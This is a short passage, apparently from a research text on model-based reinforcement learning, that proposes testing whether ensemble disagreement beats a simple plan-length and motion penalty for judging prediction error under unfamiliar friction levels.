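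The final experiment should compare real returns under a disagreement penalty with those under a simple penalty on plan length and predicted motion. Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement rises with the block's motion, and that when predictions at different horizons are pooled, the number of steps alone ranks errors as well as disagreement does. To be worth using, an ensemble would have to beat the simple penalty at unfamiliar friction levels. If it did so only after training on varied friction with motion information, designers could rely on disagreement for the kinds of change they had included in training. If it failed even then, they would need measured outcomes to decide when to distrust the model.
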